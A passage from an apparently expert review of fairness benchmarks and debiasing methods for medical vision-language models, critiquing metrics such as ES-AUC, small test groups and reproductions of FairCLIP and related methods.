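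The dataset comes from a specialist hospital, so it also leaves out anyone who never reached a specialist. Luo and colleagues cite research that found Black people were 4.4 times as likely as white people to have undiagnosed and untreated glaucoma. An equitable screening tool would most need to find these patients, but the dataset can't be used to test whether a model would find them.

In the first tests, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect glaucoma from CLIP's image vectors. The AUC was 0.77 overall, with 0.81 for men and 0.74 for women. By race, it was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.78 for white patients and 0.74 for Black patients. They concluded that CLIP and BLIP-2, another general-purpose model, favored Asian, male, non-Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients. Researchers still use the dataset to test new models, including *FairEnc* in 2026. The Harvard Ophthalmology AI Lab's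 *Harvard FairVLMed with 10,000 Samples* forbids its use for clinical decisions.

### FMBench, CARES and the sets of 2026

*FMBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned the same 10,000 scans into a test of generative models. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 generated three questions with answers from each scan's note, one of them about tests or treatment. The eight models in the study had to answer all 30,000 questions in their own words and write a clinical report for every scan.

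Wu and colleagues concluded that the models performed inconsistently across patient groups, but they did poorly for all groups. On GREEN, a measure of clinical correctness that runs from 0 to 1, the best model's scores on the questions were between 0.33 and 0.36 for each racial group. On the reports, no model scored above 0.17 for any group. The scores are low partly because the notes include medication, family history and other facts that eye scans don't show.

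Ratios between groups are meaningless when the scores are close to zero. One model's reports scored 0.011 for Asian patients and 0.005 for white patients. The first score is more than twice the second, but the reports were useless for both groups.

*CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses about 41,000 questions on 18,000 images to test models' accuracy, fairness, safety, privacy and robustness. The fairness tests use chest X-rays, eye scans, skin images and heart-disease questions about abdominal CT scans. Six models generally did best on patients aged 40 to 60 and worse on older patients. Gaps by sex were small on X-rays and eye scans but larger on CT and skin images. The models also tended to do better for Hispanic and white patients than for other racial and ethnic groups.

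Xia and colleagues attribute the age pattern to unbalanced training data, but they did not test that explanation. Older patients' images may also be harder to interpret.

Some of the scores by race are based on very little data. On chest X-rays of Native American patients, five of the six models scored 40.91%, 26.36%, 40.91%, 28.18% and 21.82%. These are all multiples of 1/110, which is what 11 answers, each marked out of ten, would produce. With about five questions per X-ray, 11 answers would come from roughly two X-rays.

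Two newer benchmarks have a narrower focus. *DUCX* introduced MIMIC-FairnessVQA, which has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 400 chest X-ray studies, balanced by sex and by age (above or below 60) but not by race. *DermoGPT* (2026) introduced DermoBench, which tests dermatology models on lesion description, diagnosis, robustness to unfamiliar images, and fairness.

| Benchmark | Images for fairness tests | Patient attributes | Task |
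|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 10,000 eye scans, 2,000 of them for testing | Race, ethnicity, gender, language, age, marital status | Detect glaucoma |
| FMBench | The same 10,000 eye scans | Race, ethnicity, gender, language | Answer questions and write reports |
| CARES | 4,676 images of four kinds | Age and sex; race for two of the four kinds | Answer open and closed questions |
| MIMIC-FairnessVQA | 400 chest X-ray studies | Age and sex | Answer six-choice questions |

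### The equity-scaled AUC

Developers like to rank models by a single number. The usual choice on Harvard-FairVLMed is the equity-scaled AUC, or ES-AUC, which lowers a model's overall AUC when the groups' AUCs differ from it. The supplement to *FairCLIP* (2024) gives the formula, in which AUCₐ is the AUC for group a:

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σₐ |AUC − AUCₐ|)

*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) prints the formula for equity-scaled AUC with a minus sign in the denominator, which would reward unequal results. The paper's own figures show that this is a misprint. For CLIP, it reports an overall AUC of 76.48%, group AUCs of 80.11%, 73.38% and 76.85%, and an equity-scaled AUC of 71.42%. The absolute differences between the group AUCs and the overall AUC add up to 0.071. Dividing 0.7648 by 1 + 0.071 gives 0.714, which matches the reported score, while dividing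 by 1 − 0.071 gives 0.823.

The correct formula has a more serious problem. Suppose two groups of equal size have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70, and the overall AUC is 0.75. (Overall AUC is not always the average of the group AUCs, but the average keeps the example simple.)

ES-AUC = 0.75 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If the model gets worse for the better-served group, so that its AUC falls ten points to match the other group's 0.70, the score rises to 0.70 even though neither group has benefited. To get the same increase without harming either group, a developer would have to raise the worse-served group's AUC from 0.70 to about 0.717. A ten-point loss for one group therefore raises the score as much as a gain of less than two points for the other.

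The result in the example holds more generally. With two equal groups whose AUCs are a and b, where a is the higher, the score is (a + b) / (2(1 + a − b)). Raising a lowers this score whenever b is above 0.5. ES-AUC therefore penalizes any improvement that benefits only the better-served group, as long as the model does better than guessing for the other. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) warns that judging models only by a fairness metric or a gap can encourage such levelling down, and ES-AUC has this problem even though it includes overall accuracy.

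Papers also use the name for two different formulas. *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum with the standard deviation of the group AUCs. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the score is 0.75/1.05, or 0.71. This score correctly falls to 0.70 if the better group's results get worse. Two papers using different formulas could report scores of 0.71 and 0.68 for the same model.

FMBench has its own composite score, Fairness-Aware Performance, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation across groups from the average score. Wu and colleagues describe weighting both the average and the standard deviation by group size, so small groups hardly affect the result. LLaVA-Med scored 0.274 on questions about English speakers and 0.158 on questions about speakers of languages other than English or Spanish, a drop of 42%, but the published deviation across language groups is only 3.9%.

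Such a composite can also give a model a higher fairness score just because it is more accurate. Wu and colleagues credit MiniCPM-V 2.6 with superior fairness, but its relative deviation by race was larger than LLaVA-Med's (3.0% compared with 1.3%). MiniCPM-V 2.6 had the higher composite because it answered more questions correctly for every group.

Some published composites do not fit the description either. LLaVA-Med scored 0.318 for Hispanic patients and 0.273 for the far more numerous non-Hispanic patients. The average weighted by group size is 0.275, and the formula can only lower it, but the published composite is 0.289.

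### How many patients a comparison needs

Suppose a model truly detects 85% of ill patients in one group and 80% in another. A standard formula gives the number of ill patients a benchmark needs in each group to detect that difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The result is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900 ill patients per group. Adding ill patients to the larger group reduces the number needed in the smaller group, but never below about 500.

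Harvard-FairVLMed has far too few patients in its smaller groups for most comparisons. According to Bakker and colleagues, 95.8% of its patients belong to one ethnic group and 97.3% to one language group. Only 4.0% are recorded as Hispanic, so a test set of 2,000 should contain about 80 Hispanic patients, perhaps 40 of them with glaucoma. If the model detected 85% of glaucoma cases in everyone else, its detection rate for Hispanic patients would have to be more than 20 percentage points lower for the test to reliably reveal the difference. The test set would need about 45,000 people to include 900 Hispanic patients with glaucoma without recruiting them deliberately.

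The published results look far more precise than this. The table gives the AUCs that Luo and colleagues report for CLIP, with their published margins, which seem to reflect only the variation between repeated training runs. The last column estimates the uncertainty from the limited number of patients, assuming that half of each group has glaucoma.

| Group | Expected patients in test set | AUC and published margin | Approximate 95% interval |
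|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,126 | 0.743 ± 0.001 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Men | 874 | 0.809 ± 0.000 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Non-Hispanic | 1,812 | 0.775 ± 0.000 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Hispanic | 80 | 0.697 ± 0.001 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| English-speaking | 1,850 | 0.773 ± 0.000 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Spanish-speaking | 34 | 0.840 ± 0.002 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The gap between men and women is well supported. The gap by ethnicity is larger, but chance could easily explain it. The apparent advantage for Spanish speakers is based on about 34 people. Under the same assumptions, chance could also explain the gap between Asian and Black patients.

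Small groups tend to lower ES-AUC. The formula adds up absolute differences, so random errors in the group AUCs reduce the score instead of cancelling out. The test set has 34 Spanish speakers and 16 speakers of other languages. Even if a model were perfectly fair, with an AUC of 0.77 for everyone, chance alone would typically move the measured AUCs for these two groups by about 0.07 and 0.10. The model's ES-AUC for language would then be around 0.77/1.17, or 0.66, which is lower than CLIP's score of 0.71.

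The same fair model would score about 0.74 for ethnicity, where the smaller group has about 80 patients. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models were fairest by ethnicity (average score 0.73) and least fair by language (0.70), but group sizes alone would produce that ranking.

Asking more questions about each image doesn't make up for having too few images. MIMIC-FairnessVQA has 2,000 questions, but a model that misreads an X-ray may get all five questions about it wrong. Depending on how closely such errors are linked, the test is equivalent to between 200 and 1,000 independent answers per sex. At 70% accuracy, the smallest gap between women and men it could reliably detect would be between about 6 and 13 percentage points.

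### Scoring free text

A generative model can give a correct answer in many different words, so a benchmark needs a rule for comparing its answer with a reference. Older scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. If the reference is "there is no evidence of glaucoma in the left eye", the answer "there is evidence of glaucoma in the left eye" gets the diagnosis wrong but scores 0.95 on ROUGE-1, a common version of ROUGE, because it contains nine of the reference's ten words. "Left eye: healthy optic nerve" agrees with the reference but scores only 0.27.

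In FMBench, a large benchmark, the ranking of two models also depended on the metric. LLaVA-Med had the best word-overlap scores on the questions, with 0.27 on one version of ROUGE against 0.21 for MiniCPM. But on GREEN, which uses a language model to look for factual errors, MiniCPM scored about 0.34 and LLaVA-Med about 0.27. Wu and colleagues think LLaVA-Med had learned medical vocabulary without understanding the questions.

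Word overlap can also miss the errors that matter most for fairness, because a key finding may take up only a few words of a long report, and leaving it out barely lowers the score. *FairLLaVA* (2026) presents pairs of chest X-ray reports in which LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, mentions a key finding for a patient in one group but omits the same finding for a patient in another. The pairs are chosen examples, so they don't show how common this is.

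Many researchers now use a language model to score answers. In CARES, GPT-4 gives each open-ended answer a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a detailed wrong answer might score higher than a brief correct one. In FMBench, Llama 3.1 estimates the percentage of points in the reference that an answer gets at least partly right. Its instructions include no penalty for invented findings, so a model could raise its score by listing as many diseases as possible.

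Both benchmarks also use the same model to write the questions and judge the answers. If Llama misinterprets a note when it writes a reference answer, it may repeat the error when judging and mark a correct response wrong. Wu and colleagues compared Llama's scores with GREEN's, but GREEN also depends on a language model and was designed for radiology reports rather than eye notes. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement with ophthalmologists would be.

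Even an unprejudiced judge can create a gap between groups. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both groups, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the incorrect answers. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers for one group but only 90% for the other, whose notes are shorter or use different terms. The measured accuracies are then 78% and 74%, a four-point gap that comes entirely from the marking. To detect this, researchers would have to check the judge against clinicians separately for each group, because average agreement would not reveal it.

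### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Mehda and colleagues argue that a model could look fair on Harvard-FairVLMed but still fail tests of calibration, invented findings, or resistance to a user who insists on a wrong answer. They don't present a single model that does all of this, but the claim is plausible, and results from Harvard-FairVLMed support part of it. Luo and colleagues further trained a large version of CLIP on the dataset's images and notes, then tested it with a linear probe and zero-shot classification.

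| AUC by method | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Zero-shot classification | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Black patients have the lowest AUC with the probe, but white patients have the lowest with zero-shot classification. The probe learns from labelled diagnoses and zero-shot classification relies on prompts, so they use different information from the same encoder. Bakker and colleagues found the same reversal, with smaller gaps, when they repeated both tests. Each gap is uncertain because the test set has only about 300 Black patients. Still, two developers who each ran a different test could disagree about which patients the model serves worst.

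General tests of stereotyping are even further removed from diagnosis. LLaVA-1.6 did very badly on the healthcare questions that Khazaie and colleagues asked about photographs of faces, but on chest X-rays in CARES, a version of it scored between 32% and 34% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. These results are compatible because a model can too readily produce judgments about people's health from their faces and still perform about equally poorly on X-rays from each group.

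Different tests may reward opposite behavior. A model that always answers "cannot tell" does well on the multiple-choice questions about faces but fails a diagnostic benchmark. Some of the open questions in the same study ask which visual cues could make a clinician wrongly assume that the person needs urgent care. A model that describes a stereotype in response may be accurately reporting a human error, and its answer reveals little about how it would treat the patient.

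It is therefore doubtful that a good score on a general stereotype benchmark predicts fair medical behavior. Running both kinds of test on many models would show directly whether the rankings agree. FMBench and the study of faces each tested eight models, which would be too few because the correlation would have to exceed 0.7 to be statistically significant.

Mehda and colleagues suggest that scores on the dimensions in CARES are correlated, so that unfair models also tend to be less factual and less robust. Xia and colleagues' results do not clearly support this. LLaVA-Med had the highest average accuracy, at 40%, but the two models they single out as more balanced by race were MedVInT, at 39%, and Qwen-VL-Chat, at 34%. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern in either direction.

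### Design rules

These failures suggest several rules for building a better benchmark:

- Start from a clinical decision and the smallest gap that would matter for it, then calculate the sample size. Small groups need deliberate recruitment, because a test set that mirrors a hospital's patients will usually contain too few of them. If the benchmark can't include enough patients from a group, its developers should say that the result for that group is unknown.
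- Take diagnoses from a biopsy, a functional test or follow-up where possible, and include borderline cases. For skin tone and other attributes that depend on judgment, record how often the people assigning the labels disagree.
- Publish each group's number of ill and healthy patients, error rates at the intended cut-off, AUC and calibration. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling patients and not only by repeating the training. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports confidence intervals from 2,000 bootstrap replicates, a practice that others could adopt as long as each replicate draws whole patients.
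- Never accept a higher composite score as proof of improvement. Compare the new model with the old one separately for each group, and report any group that does worse.
- Have clinicians who don't know the patient's group mark a sample of free-text answers from every group. Use a different model for judging than for writing the questions, and count omissions and invented findings separately.
- Include cases with the wrong image or none. Vohra points out that in a hospital an image can fail to reach the model because of a retrieval error, or because another program passes on only the description of the patient. The scoring should cover every field that hospital software might read, not only the explanation.
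- Keep some test patients private, and choose the final version of a model without looking at its test results. Bakker and colleagues found that the published code for FairCLIP, a debiasing method, appeared to select its best model on the test set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new patients.

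## Debiasing during training

Debiasing during training changes what a model learns. Developers usually start with an existing model, such as CLIP, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of medical images. To reduce bias, they might add a penalty for differences between patient groups or give some patients' data more weight. To test whether this works, researchers need to compare the debiased model with the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the debiasing method. If they compare it only with the model before fine-tuning, they credit the debiasing method with any improvement that fine-tuning alone would have produced.

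### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model fairer or less fair. Bakker and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect glaucoma from CLIP's image vectors, before and after fine-tuning CLIP on the eye scans and notes in Harvard-FairVLMed. The AUC, multiplied by 100 here and below, rose from 73 to 77 for Black patients, from 77 to 80 for white patients and from 80 to 81 for Asian patients, which shrank the largest gap between racial groups from 6.7 to 3.8 points. But the AUC for patients who spoke neither English nor Spanish fell from 75 to 67. The test set has about 16 such patients, and the overall score after fine-tuning varied by about 3 points between runs, so both the smaller racial gap and the drop for these patients are uncertain.

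Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on balanced data to remove one possible cause of bias. They chose 1,200 chest X-rays from the NIH collection, 200 for each of six diseases, divided almost equally among younger men, younger women, older men and older women. Fine-tuning made all the models they tested more accurate. It generally made GLoRIA, a dual encoder trained on CheXpert, fairer by sex and age, but made the other models less fair. In one version of MedCLIP, a combined measure of the differences in error rates between the sexes rose from 2.3% to 6.8%.

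Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect of fine-tuning depends mainly on the model, and their results don't show that it never helps. The test set had only 240 images, or about 20 per sex for each disease, so one image could change a detection rate by about 5 percentage points. Some of the changes in fairness may be due to chance.

The fairest model, GLoRIA, was also not the best for patients. After fine-tuning, its F1 scores (which combine the share of ill patients found with the share of positive results that are correct) ranged from 47% to 51% across the four patient groups. The most accurate version of MedCLIP scored 71% for younger men and only 52% for younger women, but even 52% was slightly higher than GLoRIA's score for any group.

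### FairCLIP's penalty

Luo and colleagues, who built Harvard-FairVLMed, also proposed the best-known debiasing method for medical dual encoders, FairCLIP. It adds a penalty to CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss:

Loss = contrastive loss + λ × Σₐ d(everyone's scores, group a's scores)

Each patient's score is the similarity between their image and their own note. The function d measures how far the distribution of one group's scores is from the distribution for all patients. The penalty is the sum of these distances over the groups, multiplied by a weight λ. The developer trains a separate model for each attribute, such as race or language.

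For d, FairCLIP uses the Sinkhorn distance. Imagine each set of scores as a pile of sand spread along a ruler. The basic distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose the two patients in group G have scores of 0.30 and 0.32, and the two in group H have scores of 0.24 and 0.26. Each of H's scores holds half of H's sand, while each of the four scores in the combined pile holds a quarter. The cheapest plan moves the sand as follows:

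| From group H's pile | To the combined pile | Distance | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter at 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter at 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| A quarter at 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| A quarter at 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.015 |

The total is 0.03, and by symmetry it is also 0.03 for group G. The Sinkhorn distance adds a small term favoring plans that spread the sand over many routes. This makes the distance faster to compute and lets it change smoothly during training.

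Training could reduce both distances to zero by raising group H's scores by 0.06 or by lowering group G's by 0.06. Either change reduces the penalty by the same amount. Only the contrastive loss favors raising group H's scores, because it rewards high similarity between an image and its own note.

### The reproduction

When Bakker and colleagues tried to reproduce FairCLIP in 2025, they found that the published code differed from the published method. The code replaced the similarity between a patient's image and note with the sum of the squared similarities between that image and every note in the batch, so a patient's score depended on which other patients were in the batch. It also divided each group's scores by their sum before measuring the distance, and it appeared to use the test set to choose the best version of the model.

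The researchers corrected the last problem and ran the code with the published settings, because their own search had found no better ones. They trained every model three times. The table compares plain fine-tuning with FairCLIP on zero-shot glaucoma diagnosis.

| Attribute in the penalty | Overall AUC | ES-AUC | AUC by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.1 → 66.3 | 65.3 → 60.3 | Asian 73.4 → 72.4; Black 71.5 → 68.4; white 68.7 → 64.5 |
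| Gender | 70.1 → 65.7 | 65.6 → 62.1 | Women 67.2 → 63.2; men 74.1 → 69.0 |
| Ethnicity | 70.1 → 65.3 | 63.4 → 59.5 | Non-Hispanic 70.5 → 65.7; Hispanic 59.8 → 55.9 |
| Language | 70.1 → 64.2 | 60.6 → 52.9 | English 70.3 → 64.4; Spanish 62.8 → 50.9; other 62.0 → 56.2 |

Average AUC fell for all ten groups. The gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups grew from 4.7 to 7.9 points. The gender and ethnicity gaps narrowed slightly because the better-served group in each lost more (levelling down).

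Other fairness measures can hide such losses. The version with a language penalty cut the difference in equalized odds, the largest gap in error rates between language groups, from 17.4 to 9.3 points. But its AUC for Spanish speakers was 50.9, about the same as guessing, and guessing can also equalize error rates.

The results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations in overall AUC of 1.6 to 4.2 points. For race, a t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.045, before correction for testing four attributes. With a larger image encoder, FairCLIP's AUC was between 64.7 and 68.5, compared with 67.0 for plain fine-tuning. The reproduction therefore doesn't support the claim that FairCLIP improves both accuracy and fairness, though it doesn't prove that FairCLIP does harm either.

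Bakker and colleagues also rewrote the code to match the published description. This version had an AUC of 59.5 to 71.0, depending on the attribute, and did not clearly improve on plain fine-tuning either. They emailed Luo and colleagues their preliminary results and questions but received no reply.

Two other teams have compared FairCLIP with their own methods. In *FairEnc*, FairCLIP's AUC on the same eye data was between 63.5 and 66.5, below the 68.4 of a CLIP baseline. On chest X-rays, *AdFair-CLIP* reports a slightly higher AUC for FairCLIP with a race penalty (85.1) than for CLIP (83.9). The method may work better on some data than on others, but the chest X-ray test used only 450 images.

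### Why equal similarity scores do not equalize diagnoses

FairCLIP's race penalty reduced the Sinkhorn distances it was meant to reduce. The average distance between Black patients' scores and everyone's was 12,182 in the code's units after plain fine-tuning, and 31 with the penalty. For Asian patients, it fell from 4,782 to 29. But the diagnoses became less accurate for both groups.

One reason is that the penalty compares an image with the patient's own note, while the diagnosis compares it with the prompts "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". Suppose every image in groups G and H has a similarity of 0.30 to its own note. The penalty is then zero, whatever the similarities to the two prompts are. For ill patients in group G, those similarities could be 0.27 and 0.25, so the model correctly classifies them as ill. For ill patients in group H, they could be 0.25 and 0.27,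 so the model misses all of them.

The penalty also pools ill and healthy patients. If images match notes more closely when the patient has glaucoma, a group with more glaucoma should have higher scores on average. Forcing that group's scores to match everyone else's would distort the model to remove a real difference.

A third possibility is that training shrinks the distances without making the groups more alike. For example, halving every similarity would shrink the distances but leave the ranking of patients unchanged. Bakker and colleagues did not test whether this happened. They found that the penalty for language produced smaller racial differences in error rates than the penalty for race, which is further evidence that reducing the distance between particular groups does little to control the gap in their error rates.

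### Discounting bad image-text pairs

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, extended FairCLIP to reduce the harm from misleading GPT-4 summaries of the clinical notes. Their method, Robust FairCLIP, records each batch's loss during training. If a batch's loss is unusually high or low, the method reduces that batch's influence, on the assumption that it contains bad image-text pairs.

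Discounting summaries with a high loss could hurt the patients it is supposed to help. A summary can have a high loss because it is wrong, or because the model hasn't yet learned to interpret an uncommon kind of patient. And if bad summaries are more common for minority patients, as Mehda and colleagues suspect, discounting them leaves the model with less information about those patients.

The results by ethnicity and language fit this concern, although they don't prove it. This table compares Robust FairCLIP with CLIP before any fine-tuning.

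| AUC | Asian | Black | White | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.4 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 56.6 | 63.8 | 60.8 |
| Robust FairCLIP | 75.2 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 71.2 | 61.4 |

Non-Hispanic patients gained more than 7 points and Hispanic patients gained nothing, so the gap between them doubled. No group lost accuracy, so this is not levelling down, but by both ethnicity and language, the group for which CLIP was already most accurate gained the most. By race, however, White patients, for whom CLIP was least accurate, gained about 8 points, while Black patients, for whom it was most accurate, gained about 2. For both ethnicity and language, ES-AUC was lower than the figures Bansal and colleagues list for the original FairCLIP.

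The comparison also lacks a control model fine-tuned without the fairness penalty. Robust FairCLIP's overall AUC was 70.8, against 63.7 for CLIP without fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning reached 70.1 in the reproduction of FairCLIP, so it could account for nearly all of the gain. In the only outside test among these studies, *FairEnc* reports AUCs of 65.0 to 67.3 for Robust FairCLIP, again below the CLIP baseline of 68.4. When the penalty targeted ethnicity, the AUC for Hispanic patients was 52, compared with 62 for the baseline.

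The results look better in a second experiment, which used BLIP-2 instead of CLIP. AUC rose for every group, including from 63 to 71 for Hispanic patients. But Bansal and colleagues don't report variation between runs for either experiment, and the test set has few Hispanic patients.

### Training against a classifier that guesses the group

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the patient's group from the image and text vectors. In *AdFair-CLIP*, a small neural network called a discriminator is trained to predict each patient's race or sex from these vectors. The two encoders are trained to match X-rays with reports while making the discriminator fail. If this works, the vectors no longer contain any information about the group that this discriminator can use.

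The researchers trained their model on CheXpert Plus, which adds reports to CheXpert, and compared it with CLIP trained on the same data without the discriminator. They tested both models on 450 X-rays balanced by race and sex.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates by race | Gap in error rates by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.8% | 4.8 points | 15.8 points |
| AdFair-CLIP | 60.9% | 1.9 points | 6.0 points |

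The method is compared with the right baseline, and overall accuracy rose. Since the test set has equal numbers from each racial group, the method can't have made diagnoses less accurate for every group, but it could have done so for one. Readers can't check this without accuracy figures for each group.

The difference in accuracy amounts to about 14 of the 450 images. Each disease has 90 images, or 30 per racial group, so one image changes a group's detection rate for a disease by 3.3 points. The researchers averaged three runs of each model, and the scores had standard deviations of up to 5.2 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement was smaller when they trained the encoders on MIMIC-CXR and then adapted them to CheXpert, where the racial gap in error rates fell from 11.7 to 8.2 points. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment.

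Even complete success against the discriminator wouldn't guarantee fairer diagnoses, because a model can encode a patient's group without using it.

### Debiasing both encoders for several attributes

FairCLIP and AdFair-CLIP require a separate model for each attribute, which is impractical for a hospital because every patient has a race, a sex and a language at once. *FairEnc* trains one model for race, gender, ethnicity and language together.

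For the text encoder, the language model Qwen rewrites each note once without demographic details and five times with random ones. Training then pulls together the vectors for different versions of the same patient's note and pushes apart those for different patients. If one version describes a Black woman and another an Asian man with the same disease, the encoder can match them most easily by ignoring the demographic details.

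For the image encoder, the method combines discriminators with a second penalty. It learns a "dictionary" of 64 standard vectors and describes each image by its similarity to each one. It penalizes the mutual information between these descriptions and the patient's group, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. This penalty is zero for gender if images of men and women resemble the 64 vectors in the same proportions on average.

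On Harvard-FairVLMed, FairEnc had a zero-shot AUC of 74.0, compared with 68.4 for CLIP. The CLIP baseline's results varied between runs, which suggests that the researchers had fine-tuned it too. Average AUC rose for every group, for example from 70 to 75 for Black patients and from 56 to 68 for Spanish speakers, so FairEnc did not improve fairness by making performance worse for any group. Fairness improved for every attribute except ethnicity, where non-Hispanic patients gained more than Hispanic patients and the gap in error rates grew from 6.9 to 11.0 points.

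FairEnc's gains in fairness depend heavily on the exact settings. The researchers varied the strength of three parts of the training one at a time, testing 12 alternatives to the chosen settings. Averaged over the four attributes, the gap in error rates was 10.5 points for CLIP without debiasing and 8.7 for FairEnc with the chosen settings. All 12 alternatives had larger gaps than CLIP, between 12.4 and 16.0 points, even when one strength was only halved or doubled. The combination of attributes mattered just as much. A model debiased for race and language alone had an average AUC of only 61.9, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

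The researchers also tested FairEnc on 1,158 color photographs of the retina from 656 patients in Egypt. Because these photographs look very different from the American scans, the researchers trained a new linear classifier on each model's vectors. The effect on accuracy reversed on these photographs.

| AUC in Egypt | Women | Men | Aged 0–30 | 30–60 | 60–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.0 | 72.9 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
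| FairEnc | 71.8 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 66.6 | 68.9 |

On the Egyptian images, FairEnc had the smallest gaps in error rates of all the methods tested, but its AUC was lower than CLIP's for every group. *FairEnc* describes this as the familiar trade-off between performance and fairness, but "levelling down" is more accurate because the gaps shrank without improving diagnosis for any group. The size of the loss is uncertain because FairEnc's overall AUC had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. This result is hard for outsiders to check because the Egyptian images are private, and no independent team seems to have repeated the American experiment.

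### Penalizing the accuracy gap directly

A more direct method is to penalize the gap in accuracy. Gu, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (December 2025), where they adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose generative model, to the Harvard eye scans. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here equal to 0.24% of the model's parameters.

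Training can't optimize accuracy directly because accuracy counts right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change smoothly as the model's weights change. The researchers replaced it with "soft accuracy", the average probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. Their penalty is the soft accuracy of the best-served group minus that of the worst-served group, multiplied by a chosen coefficient.

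This penalty encourages levelling down, because it pushes the model to give correct diagnoses higher probabilities in the worst-served group and lower probabilities in the best-served group. The ordinary loss works against the lowering but may not prevent it.

Gu and colleagues also tested reweighting, which gives patients from small groups up to ten times the usual influence on training. The published percentages imply the following numbers of correct diagnoses.

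| Method | Non-Hispanic (1,816) | Hispanic (76) | Unknown (108) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 970 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 points |
| Gap penalty, weight 0.5 | 971 | 44 | 56 | 6.04 points |
| Reweighting | 965 | 41 | 57 | 1.17 points |

The researchers report that reweighting reduced disparities by 69%. But the number of correct diagnoses did not rise in any group, and it fell by seven overall. The gap shrank because the model correctly diagnosed two fewer Hispanic patients, the group for which it had been most accurate. The penalty's apparent failure is just as insubstantial. The gap widened because the model correctly diagnosed one more Hispanic patient and one fewer patient of unknown ethnicity.

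All the models were right only about 53% of the time, so they had barely learned to detect glaucoma, and each result comes from a single training run. The penalty also had an erratic effect, reducing the gap to about 2 points at weights of 0.1 and 1.0 but increasing it at the weight between them. This may be because the program processed patients two at a time. If it also calculated the penalty separately for each pair, both patients would belong to the same ethnic group in about 82% of cases, and there would be no gap to penalize.

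*EQPO* (2025) instead uses weighting in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to a question and learns from the ones that earn higher rewards. EQPO adjusts how strongly each answer affects the model to give small or poorly served groups more influence. If patients' groups are unknown, it clusters similar cases and treats each cluster as a group. Across seven datasets and five types of medical data, the largest gap in F1 scores for one model was 43% smaller than with the standard version of the same training method, which is the right control. For MedGemma, the average F1 score was 12.5% higher than with other debiasing methods. The higher average makes it unlikely that EQPO narrowed gaps by making the model worse overall, although a small group could still have lost accuracy. No independent team seems to have tested this method or the one that penalizes accuracy gaps.

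### Fairer reports

Models that write radiology reports need a different approach, because a report can mention many findings and has no single score to equalize across groups. *FairLLaVA* is designed to remove information about race, age and sex from the language model's internal vectors during training.

In each training step, a small classifier first learns to predict the patient's groups from the vectors. The program then freezes the classifier and adjusts the report-writing model. It compares the classifier's confidence in a patient's group when given that patient's vectors with its confidence in the same group when given other patients' vectors. Training penalizes both this difference and errors in the report. When the difference is zero, the classifier gets no information about the group from the patient's vectors.

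The researchers trained the model on about 400,000 MIMIC-CXR images and compared it with LLaVA-Rad. They also tested a simpler adversarial method, in which the classifier finishes its training before debiasing begins. The table shows two measures of report quality, GREEN and RadGraph-F1, each from 0 to 100. FMBench also uses GREEN. RadGraph-F1 compares the findings and their locations in the generated report with those in the radiologist's report. The gaps are the differences in score between the best- and worst-served groups.

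| Measure and model | Overall | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1, LLaVA-Rad | 29.8 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| RadGraph-F1, FairLLaVA | 28.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| RadGraph-F1, adversarial method | 10.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| GREEN, FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
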